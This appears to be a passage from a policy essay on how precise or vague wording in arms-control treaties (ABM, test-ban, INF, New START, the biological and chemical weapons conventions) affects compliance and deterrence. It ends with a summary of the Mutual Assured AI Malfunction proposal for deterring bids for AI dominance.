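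The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" caused trouble again in the 1990s, when the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in 1991. The treaty allowed such defences unless they could counter "strategic" missiles or were tested in an ABM mode, but it gave no number to separate strategic missiles from shorter-range ones. After four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in September 1997. Under these statements, an interceptor with a speed of up to 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if its owner never tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. An intercontinental missile's warhead arrives at about 7 kilometres per second, so a target within these limits does not simulate one well. The target limits also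 applied to faster interceptors, but each party would judge for itself whether those complied in other respects.

The 1997 statements supplied the agreed test that had been missing since 1972, based on a target missile's speed and range, which the other side could observe in flight. Although the test settled the meaning of the phrase, the statements never entered into force. Many Republican senators wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty altogether, and President Clinton did not submit the statements to the Senate. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

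### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars left much less room for argument. Article VI allowed new ones only along the edge of a party's national territory, facing outward. The treaty restricted them because they can also guide interceptors and large radars take years to build, so a network of them deep inside a country would be a useful start on a national missile defence.

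In the summer of 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States charged that the radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The Soviet Union could not claim that Krasnoyarsk was on the edge of the country, so it said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The siting rule was exact about place and direction, but it did not apply to space-tracking radars. The defence was weak because the radar resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere and pointed at a gap in their coverage. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished building. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernising its early-warning radars in Greenland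 and Britain. The treaty restricted radars deployed "in the future", and the two sides disagreed about whether a rebuilt radar was a new one.

The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it had been an open violation of the treaty.

The exact rule did not prevent the violation, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit it. The admission came when it did because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting strategic weapons, and the United States would not conclude one while the radar stood. But the wording affected what he had to admit. When the two countries argued about the SS-19, each could keep believing its own reading, and they eventually compromised. At Krasnoyarsk, a map was enough to show that the radar was in the wrong place, so Soviet leaders had no other defense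 once they stopped claiming that it was for space tracking.

### What counts as a "nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion. The drafters took the phrase from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which has no definition either.

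The Hiroshima bombing was clearly a nuclear explosion. The borderline cases are laboratory-scale experiments. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A hydronuclear experiment does start one, but the reaction lasts only briefly and may release less energy than the chemical explosives around it. Some laser experiments also release a little energy by fusing hydrogen.

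Early in the negotiations, the United States wanted to allow experiments with yields of up to a few pounds of TNT, Russia wanted about ten tons, and France wanted a hundred tons or more. A limit that suited one state's laboratories would have handicapped another's, and states without nuclear weapons objected to any limit above zero. In August 1995 France and then the United States announced that they would accept a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield, and the other nuclear powers agreed over the following year. This zero-yield understanding forbids hydronuclear experiments but permits subcritical ones.

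The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not define a nuclear explosion in the text. A definition would have had to list what remained legal, which might have revealed how weapons work and would have invited each laboratory to look for gaps. They chose a short ban without exceptions and relied on statements by the nuclear powers about what it meant. Before the Russian parliament approved ratification in 2000, Russian officials told it that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. American opponents of the treaty, which the Senate had rejected in 1999, replied that nothing in the text bound Russia or China to the American understanding.

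The treaty has not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Until the treaty takes effect, the nuclear powers mostly rely on their own promises not to test, and each chooses the wording of its promise.

Verification is better than this suggests, but it cannot detect the smallest tests. The treaty organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network that listens for vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Its designers meant it to detect an explosion of about 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere, and it can detect smaller ones at known test sites. In 2006, while still incomplete, it picked up North Korea's first test, which was below 1,000 tons. But a state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large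 underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In the best case this weakens the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so that 700 tons would look like 10. The network cannot detect a hydronuclear experiment with a yield of a few pounds of TNT. The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force.

In May 2019 the director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to its moratorium "in a manner consistent with the zero-yield standard". Two weeks later the agency said more firmly that Russia had carried out tests that created nuclear yield. Russia denied it and pointed out that it had ratified the treaty and the United States had not. In 2020 the State Department also expressed concern about China, citing excavation and year-round preparations at the Lop Nur test site and interruptions in data from monitoring stations in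 China. China rejected these concerns as groundless.

In the autumn of 2025, President Trump ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, then accused Russia and China in an interview of testing secretly. Both countries denied it. The word "testing" was unclear, since he could have meant missile tests, subcritical experiments or full nuclear explosions. His energy secretary said on 2 November that there would be no nuclear explosions, but three days later Vladimir Putin still asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

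The most specific charge came in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The head of the treaty organisation replied that its network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion. It later emerged that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, too weak for the organisation to identify a cause. As Reuters reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, China called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to fabricate excuses for resuming American tests.

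A definition would hardly have changed the dispute with China. An explosion of several hundred tons is a nuclear explosion under any reading of the term, and China does not dispute this. It denies that the test happened. The evidence that the United States has published cannot prove that it did, and a lack of detections by a monitoring network would not settle the question either, because decoupling is meant to hide the signal. Trump's 2025 order gives China some reason to suspect the American motive, but the accusation may still be true.

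The wording matters somewhat more in the Russian case. If the activity was a series of hydronuclear experiments, Russia could later admit to them and argue that they were too small to be explosions. A written definition would rule out that argument, but Russia has not made it and has only denied the charge. A written threshold of four pounds or ten tons would not have helped either, because foreign instruments struggle to measure such small yields, and the parties would have argued about an experiment's yield as well as its existence. Under a zero limit, they do not have to argue about yield, since any proof of a self-sustaining chain reaction is proof of a breach.

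Most of the work that could settle these charges is therefore technical. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the aim was to get better at recognising decoupled nuclear tests, the kind of secret test that China is accused of conducting.

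Access to the sites would help more. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported on 6 October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*, that the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. They connect this with China's growing arsenal and the absence of arms control between the United States and Russia. If the visits included Lop Nur and Nevada, inspectors could look for the cavity a decoupled test requires and the long-lived radioactive material it leaves behind.

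## Where exact limits fail, and how broad bans are combined with lists

Exact limits have weaknesses, even though exact wording settled the argument over heavy missiles and left Soviet leaders unable to justify the radar at Krasnoyarsk. States build right up to a limit, and engineers invent things its drafters did not foresee. Parties who agree on what a limit means can also disagree about whether one of them has crossed it.

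### The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre line

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, had all of these problems. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and never have such missiles again. It still allowed missiles on ships and aircraft. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

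The Arms Control Association's text of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) shows how hard the drafters worked on precision. One article defines fifteen terms, and another lists the existing missiles by name so that nobody could argue about their ranges. The list mattered for the Soviet SS-23, which Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev gave it up anyway, which angered his generals.

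The drafters wrote rules for measuring the range of new missiles. A ballistic missile's range was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" before its fuel ran out.

The rule for ballistic missiles was easy to apply but also to exploit. In 2012 Russia flew a new missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 kilometres, probably with a light load. That one flight was enough to classify it as an intercontinental missile, which the INF Treaty did not cover. Russia then tested it at about 2,000 kilometres, a typical distance for the weapons the treaty had abolished. The treaty's text allowed this, and American officials did not call it a breach.

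The treaty ended over a charge the State Department made in July 2014, that Russia had broken it with a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the department gave no details at first, and the United States released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, only in late 2017.

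In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had developed the banned missile. The treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, as long as the launcher was used only for tests. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range. The shorter test didn't make the missile legal, because the treaty's range limit applied to how far a cruise missile could fly, regardless of how far it flew in a particular test.

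Russia disputed the facts rather than that reading. It said that the 9M729 was an upgrade of a legal missile and that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. The United States had given Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved, but it published little of this, presumably to protect its sources, so members of the public had to decide which government to believe. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018.

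The treaty had once allowed better checks. Resident inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country, and others visited bases at short notice, but these rights ended in May 2001, after thirteen years. Coats said the 9M729 programme had started "probably by the mid-2000s".

The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's counterpart to the Standing Consultative Commission, met over the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress. In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, the American under-secretary for arms control, argued that an inspection would not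 confirm how far the missile could fly. She was right about a static display, and a demonstration flight could also have misled observers, because Russia could have loaded less fuel. Inspectors would have learned more by measuring the fuel tank and engine.

In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the 480-kilometre figure was almost certainly false.

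### Target missiles, armed drones and launchers

Russia answered the American charge with three of its own. These were mostly about meaning, and they show how exact definitions age.

Russia's oldest complaint was that the rockets the United States fires as targets in missile defence tests were in effect intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty exempted boosters used only to test other objects, provided that a party launched them from fixed, above-ground launchers at listed research sites and had no more than 35 such launchers. An interceptor is plainly another object, so the American case was strong.

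The complaint about armed drones had better support in the text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path, and it covered ground-launched ones that deliver weapons. An American Reaper drone fits every part of that definition and can fly much further than 500 kilometres. The United States replied that a drone takes off from a runway, releases its weapons and returns, whereas a missile flies one way. This reading fits the treaty's purpose better, and Russia was developing armed drones itself. Still, the drafters had not written "one-way", probably because they had no reason to in 1987, and the commission could have fixed the omission with one sentence.

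The dispute over launchers was more serious. From 2016 the United States operated a missile defence site in Romania that used the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Under the treaty, once a launcher had contained or launched a forbidden missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of that missile. The United States answered that the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks and had never done so. The dispute depended on whether the two versions were the same "type", a word used throughout the treaty but never defined for launchers. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. American officials said that the test system differed from the one in Romania, but the test showed that Russia's concern was reasonable.

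The two sides were still not equally guilty. Even if Russia was right about the launchers, the United States could have addressed the concern with inspections or a visible modification. The 9M729, by contrast, was a class of forbidden missile that Russia had deployed in several battalions.

When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he also cited China, which was not a party and was building missiles in the range the treaty banned. More exact wording would not have solved that problem. The United States suspended its participation on 2 February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

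### What remains between the United States and Russia

The limits on longer-range weapons had a similar problem. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article on superpower arms control in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that SALT I made the balance less stable by capping launchers but not warheads. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker can target only 500 silos. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Because the number of targets was fixed, every extra warhead made a first strike more tempting. The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985, as Cameron recounts, that negotiators were arguing over numbers while the race in technology went on.

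Later treaties did count warheads. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. But each heavy bomber counted as one warhead (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), so 50 bombers that could carry 16 weapons each counted as 50 warheads rather than 800. The parties also stayed near the ceiling. Kimball's *New START on the Brink* reports a US finding that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit in 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it.

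According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia brought a new heavy missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle under New START, but its nuclear-powered cruise missile and its underwater drone remained outside the treaty. The glide vehicle was mounted on an intercontinental missile, which the treaty already covered.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, stopping data exchanges but promising to respect the treaty's numerical limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia and the United States had no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The United States gave no formal answer, and an American official said later that month that he knew of no informal agreement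 (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

A few Cold War agreements survive, such as one of 1971 on preventing accidental nuclear war. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, a Russian newspaper commentary, they reduce the risk of misunderstanding but do not limit arsenals. One exact limit does seem to remain on paper, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The treaty renews every five years unless a party gives notice, and neither the United States nor Russia appears to have done so. Neither has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the ceiling restricts little in practice.

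Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On* that they promised dialogue but announced no concrete agreement. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits.

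### The general-purpose criterion

Unlike the INF Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, sets no numerical limits and names no organism. In Article I the parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans a whole class of items except those held for permitted purposes. Under this rule a vaccine laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax bacteria, but a state may not fill a warehouse with them.

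The criterion has outlasted major changes in biology because it does not depend on what the items are. In 1973 researchers in California moved genes from one species into bacteria, and in 2002 an American team assembled poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. If the drafters had instead listed the dozen diseases that armies were studying in 1971, each of these advances would have opened a gap in the list. Under the criterion, a new organism is illegal as soon as somebody makes it for a weapon. In 1986 the parties confirmed at a review conference that the convention covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones. Because they adopted this statement by consensus, it also carries weight under the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation.

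A ban that depends on purpose is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the purpose. The convention does not specify how much anthrax a defensive programme needs. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to learn how well it would work. American officials called the work defensive. Critics answered that Article I allows agents and toxins for protective purposes but separately bans weapons designed to deliver them, with no such exception. The critics' reading fits the text better, though a government that wants to defend against a weapon has some reason to study one. The convention has no body that could have ruled on the matter.

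### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, and Western governments accepted a treaty they could not verify. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

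The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the convention's official documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

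In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

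A more exact text would not have helped. Soviet officials denied that the work existed; they did not claim that smallpox in missile warheads served a peaceful purpose. The criterion's breadth made the denial a little easier, since a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant. The lack of inspections also affected what the Soviet scientists believed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had been sure that the United States was running a secret programme too. Inspections of American sites might have made that harder to believe.

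From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections had some force. A weapons programme can fit in a small building and destroy its cultures in hours, so finding nothing in a laboratory is weaker evidence of compliance than finding a missile silo empty.

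### Lists, declarations and a permanent organisation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, combines the same criterion with exact rules. It defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

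The convention then lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which set out what states must declare and what inspectors may visit:

| Where the chemical appears | Example | Main exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | A plant must declare it above 1 tonne a year |
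| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | A plant must declare it above 30 tonnes a year |
| On no list | Chlorine | No declaration, but the general ban applies |

The last row shows why the convention needs both parts. Chlorine is so common in industry and water treatment that declaring it all would be pointless, but the cylinders of it that Syrian forces dropped on towns were still chemical weapons. Investigators from the convention's permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

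The Novichok nerve agents tested the general ban. Soviet chemists developed them late in the Cold War, and people who worked on them have said that one aim was to use ingredients that would not appear on control lists. In March 2018 somebody used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was not on any schedule, but the general ban already made it illegal to use as a weapon, so Russia could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was unlisted.

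The parties then changed the list. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which do not need ratification by every member. The OPCW's conference of member states adopted two additions to Schedule 1 by consensus in November 2019, one of them on a Russian proposal. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, using the added ones would have been legal until then.

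In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Inspectors watched the destruction, which the Biological Weapons Convention never provided for. The system works best on weapons a state has declared. Syria still hid part of its stock, and the Salisbury attack suggests that Russia's declarations were also incomplete.

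### The exemption for law enforcement

The chemical convention also leaves a term open, since it lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control" as a permitted purpose but does not define law enforcement. It does define riot control agents, as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects wear off soon after exposure ends, and it bans their use as a method of warfare.

In October 2002 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol based on drugs related to fentanyl, a strong opioid, and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. The aerosol was not a riot control agent, because its effects did not wear off quickly.

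On the permissive reading, the word "including" shows that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so police may use other toxic chemicals as long as these are not in Schedule 1 and the types and quantities suit the purpose. Its supporters can point to lethal injection, which some members used for executions when they signed. Supporters of the strict reading object that the permissive one would let an army develop knockout gases, call them police equipment and have them ready for war, which the convention exists to prevent. The wording somewhat favours the permissive reading, while the convention's object and purpose favour the strict one.

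The dispute lasted almost twenty years. In December 2021 the conference decided, by 85 votes to 10, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia, whose conduct had caused the dispute, voted against, as did China. The decision is the convention's nearest equivalent to an agreed statement, but because Russia objected, it can still argue under the Vienna rules that the vote does not bind it. The decision does at least make the permissive reading harder to use as an excuse.

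The rule on riot control agents in battle, by contrast, is clear. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using them against Ukrainian troops, along with the choking agent chloropicrin. Russia denied it, and the dispute has been about samples and who released the gas.

### What the combined design costs

The chemical convention combines a broad ban defined by purpose, exact lists that members can amend, and a body that checks facts and interprets open terms. Because of the ban, a state with a hostile purpose gains nothing by staying just under a listed quantity. The lists give inspectors something definite to count. If the INF Treaty had similarly banned any ground-based system meant to deliver a warhead to a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, Russia would have found it harder to defend the RS-26.

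A broad ban combined with lists suits activities that the parties have given up altogether. The United States and Russia wanted to keep large nuclear arsenals, so they needed a numerical limit. A ban on nuclear weapons "for hostile purposes" would have been useless to them. States can combine a ceiling with lists and a standing commission, as the United States and Russia did in New START through its protocol, agreed statements and technical annexes, but the ceiling still doesn't cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

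Negotiating exact limits is also slow. Governments set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the text in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The biological convention took about three years. New START took less than a year, but its negotiators could reuse definitions from the 1991 START treaty.

Delay can do harm even when it produces a better text. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, describe two states that spend years on verification rules for a reduction in their forces. If economic pressure makes one of them cut its forces in the meantime, both may lose the data that monitoring would have given them. Kartchner and Pitman contrast this with the initiatives of 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty. Such informal accords replace detailed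 definitions with looser transparency measures. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept its side, but they had no agreed procedure for checking.

Intrusive inspections were harder to accept. In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections anywhere, at short notice and with no right of refusal. Few expected the Soviet Union to agree, but it accepted the principle in 1987. The United States then had to consider foreign inspectors at its own secret sites, and in 1991 it proposed a weaker version. Under the final text, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but the inspected state may cover equipment and has up to 108 hours before it must let the team inside the perimeter.

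American law went further. The 1998 act that put the convention into effect lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate consented to ratification on the condition that no sample leave the country for analysis. Other members copied some of these restrictions. No state has requested a challenge inspection, even after the Salisbury poisonings, so nobody knows whether a great power would allow one.

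## Whether an unclear threshold deters better than a clear one

Rivals who cannot agree on a treaty or on inspections can still restrain each other with threats, as the United States tried to do with Iraq and Syria over chemical weapons. Strategic ambiguity can leave a rival unsure where the line is, what would happen if it crossed that line, or both. A rival reacts differently to each kind of doubt.

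### The line and the response

Article 5 of the NATO treaty sets a fairly clear threshold but leaves the response open. An armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". A minefield with a warning sign but no map is the reverse, because people know what a mine does but not where the mines are.

American policy on Taiwan combines clear and unclear thresholds. The United States does not say whether it would fight for the island. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the AI safety institute MIRI, David Abecassis takes the implicit line to be the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. That line is clear, but it is much less clear how the United States would respond to a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island. China has put the most pressure on Taiwan through actions well short of an invasion. Since 2022 its military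 aircraft have routinely crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which they rarely did before.

In January 1991, before the war over Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response". Bush had privately ruled out nuclear weapons, but the phrase allowed Iraq to fear them. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but it set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Both thresholds were clear and the threat was the same for each, so the vagueness of the response cannot explain the difference. Saddam could probably imagine a nuclear response to a chemical attack but not to oil fires.

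In August 2012, Barack Obama said that his calculations about Syria would change if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons began moving around or being used. He did not define the threshold precisely or say how he would respond. American intelligence concluded the following June that Syrian forces had used sarin on a small scale several times. In August 2013, a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, then accepted a Russian proposal that Syria give up its stocks. The Syrian government may have taken "a whole bunch" to mean that a little was tolerable, though nobody outside it knows how it reasoned.

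### Advancing just short of a line

The American economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known arguments for both clear lines and uncertain responses. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he describes a child whose parents have told it to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, stands up, then wades a little, and no step differs enough from the last to justify punishment. Strategists call this salami slicing. Schelling recommended lines that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a river, or the difference between using no poison gas and using some. A limit that allowed some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

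*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises what Schelling thought a deterrent threat needs. The deterring state must communicate the threat clearly, make it credible and aim it at something the rival values. It must also reassure the rival that it will not be punished if it complies. An unclear line especially weakens this reassurance, because a rival that does not know where the line is cannot be sure it is complying.

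In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argues that a threat can deter by leaving something to chance. A United States promise to start a nuclear war over West Berlin was not credible, because keeping it would have been close to suicide. But the United States could credibly start a smaller fight that neither it nor the Soviet Union fully controlled, and the risk of that fight growing might be enough to deter. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, on which two climbers tied together might slip at any point. The threshold for falling is uncertain, but both climbers can see the slope and know when they have stepped onto it.

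The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states gain ground without provoking the war their rival has threatened. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory, and 13 in which a public threat made the owner hand it over. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) describes crises as contests in which each side looks for moves that fall just short of the other's line. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western allies flew in supplies, which left Soviet forces to choose between shooting down unarmed aircraft and letting them land.

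Supporters of ambiguity can use this research to argue that an exact line encourages a rival to go right up to it, as Russia did with the RS-26 missile. But Altman counts imprecise wording among the weaknesses that an advancing state exploits, along with conduct the defender cannot verify and cases the line leaves out. A state that blurs its line to keep a rival from approaching also makes it easier for the rival to claim that it never crossed.

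### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers helps explain when an unclear threshold works. A rival chooses a level of some activity from 0 to 10 and gains one unit per level. If it goes above the threshold, it triggers a response that takes away *L* units. The rival either knows that the threshold is 6 or believes that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8. It chooses the level with the highest expected value.

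| Cost of crossing (*L*) | Line known to be at 6 | Line somewhere from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Stops at 6, since going to 10 is worth −2 | Stops at 4, since going to 10 is worth −2 |
| 5 | Stops at 6, since going to 10 is worth only 5 | Goes to 10, worth 5, since stopping at 4 is worth only 4 |
| 3 | Goes to 10, worth 7 | Goes to 10, worth 7 |

When *L* is 12, the unclear line deters better. Each level past 4 gains the rival 1 but adds a 25 percent chance of losing 12, an expected loss of 3, so the rival stops at 4, before the uncertain range begins. The defender gets two more levels of restraint than an exact line would give.

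When the penalty *L* is 5, the clear line deters the rival but the unclear one does not. Under the unclear line, the rival still has no reason to go slightly past 4, because each further level gains it 1 and adds an average penalty of 1.25. But going all the way to 10 brings it 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than the 4 it gets by playing safe. If it knew that the line was at 6, it could get 6 by playing safe and would have no reason to cross. The unclear line reduces the reward for obedience without increasing the penalty for defiance.

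When *L* is 3, even a clear line fails to deter, because defiance is worth 7 and obedience is worth 6. The clear line deters if *L* is above 4, and the unclear one only if *L* is above 6.

In the middle case, even a cautious rival does not stay back, at least if it is sure of the response. Going to 10 crosses the line wherever the line is, so the rival chooses a certain 5 over a certain 4.

A state whose threats are doubted needs a clear line more than a state whose threats everybody believes. Suppose a rival knows the line is at 6 and that crossing it carries a 40 percent chance of a loss of 12. The expected loss is 4.8, which is more than the 4 needed to deter the rival when the line is clear, so it stops at 6. It would stop at even lower odds if it disliked risk. If the line is also unclear, deterrence requires an expected loss of 6, so a rival that considers only the average outcome goes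 to 10.

The defender also has to guess how its rival sees the cost, *L*. If the defender thinks *L* is either 12 or 5, a clear line holds the rival at 6 in both cases. An unclear line holds it at 4 if *L* is 12 but lets it go to 10 if *L* is 5. The unclear line gives a lower average only if *L* is more than two-thirds likely to be 12, and even then the defender may not want to risk a 10.

The model also overstates how well ambiguity deters, because it allows the rival only one move. In practice a rival can advance, see that nothing happens and conclude that the line is further on. If it thinks the line is more likely to be near the middle of the range than near the ends, a small first step past 4 is nearly safe, so it has a reason to start.

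### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed proposal for deterrence in AI combines an unclear line with an uncertain response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state cannot accept a rival's sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding a way to disable their nuclear weapons, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

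*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would deter such bids because nobody would expect them to succeed. The responses would escalate, starting with spying on the rival's developers. A state could then steal a model or secretly spoil its training, and go on to attack data centres or their power plants openly, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. Beyond that, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

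Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept each superpower open to retaliation. States would agree not to put their data centres out of reach, for example by burying them. They would also build the centres far from cities, explain the escalation ladder to each other, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

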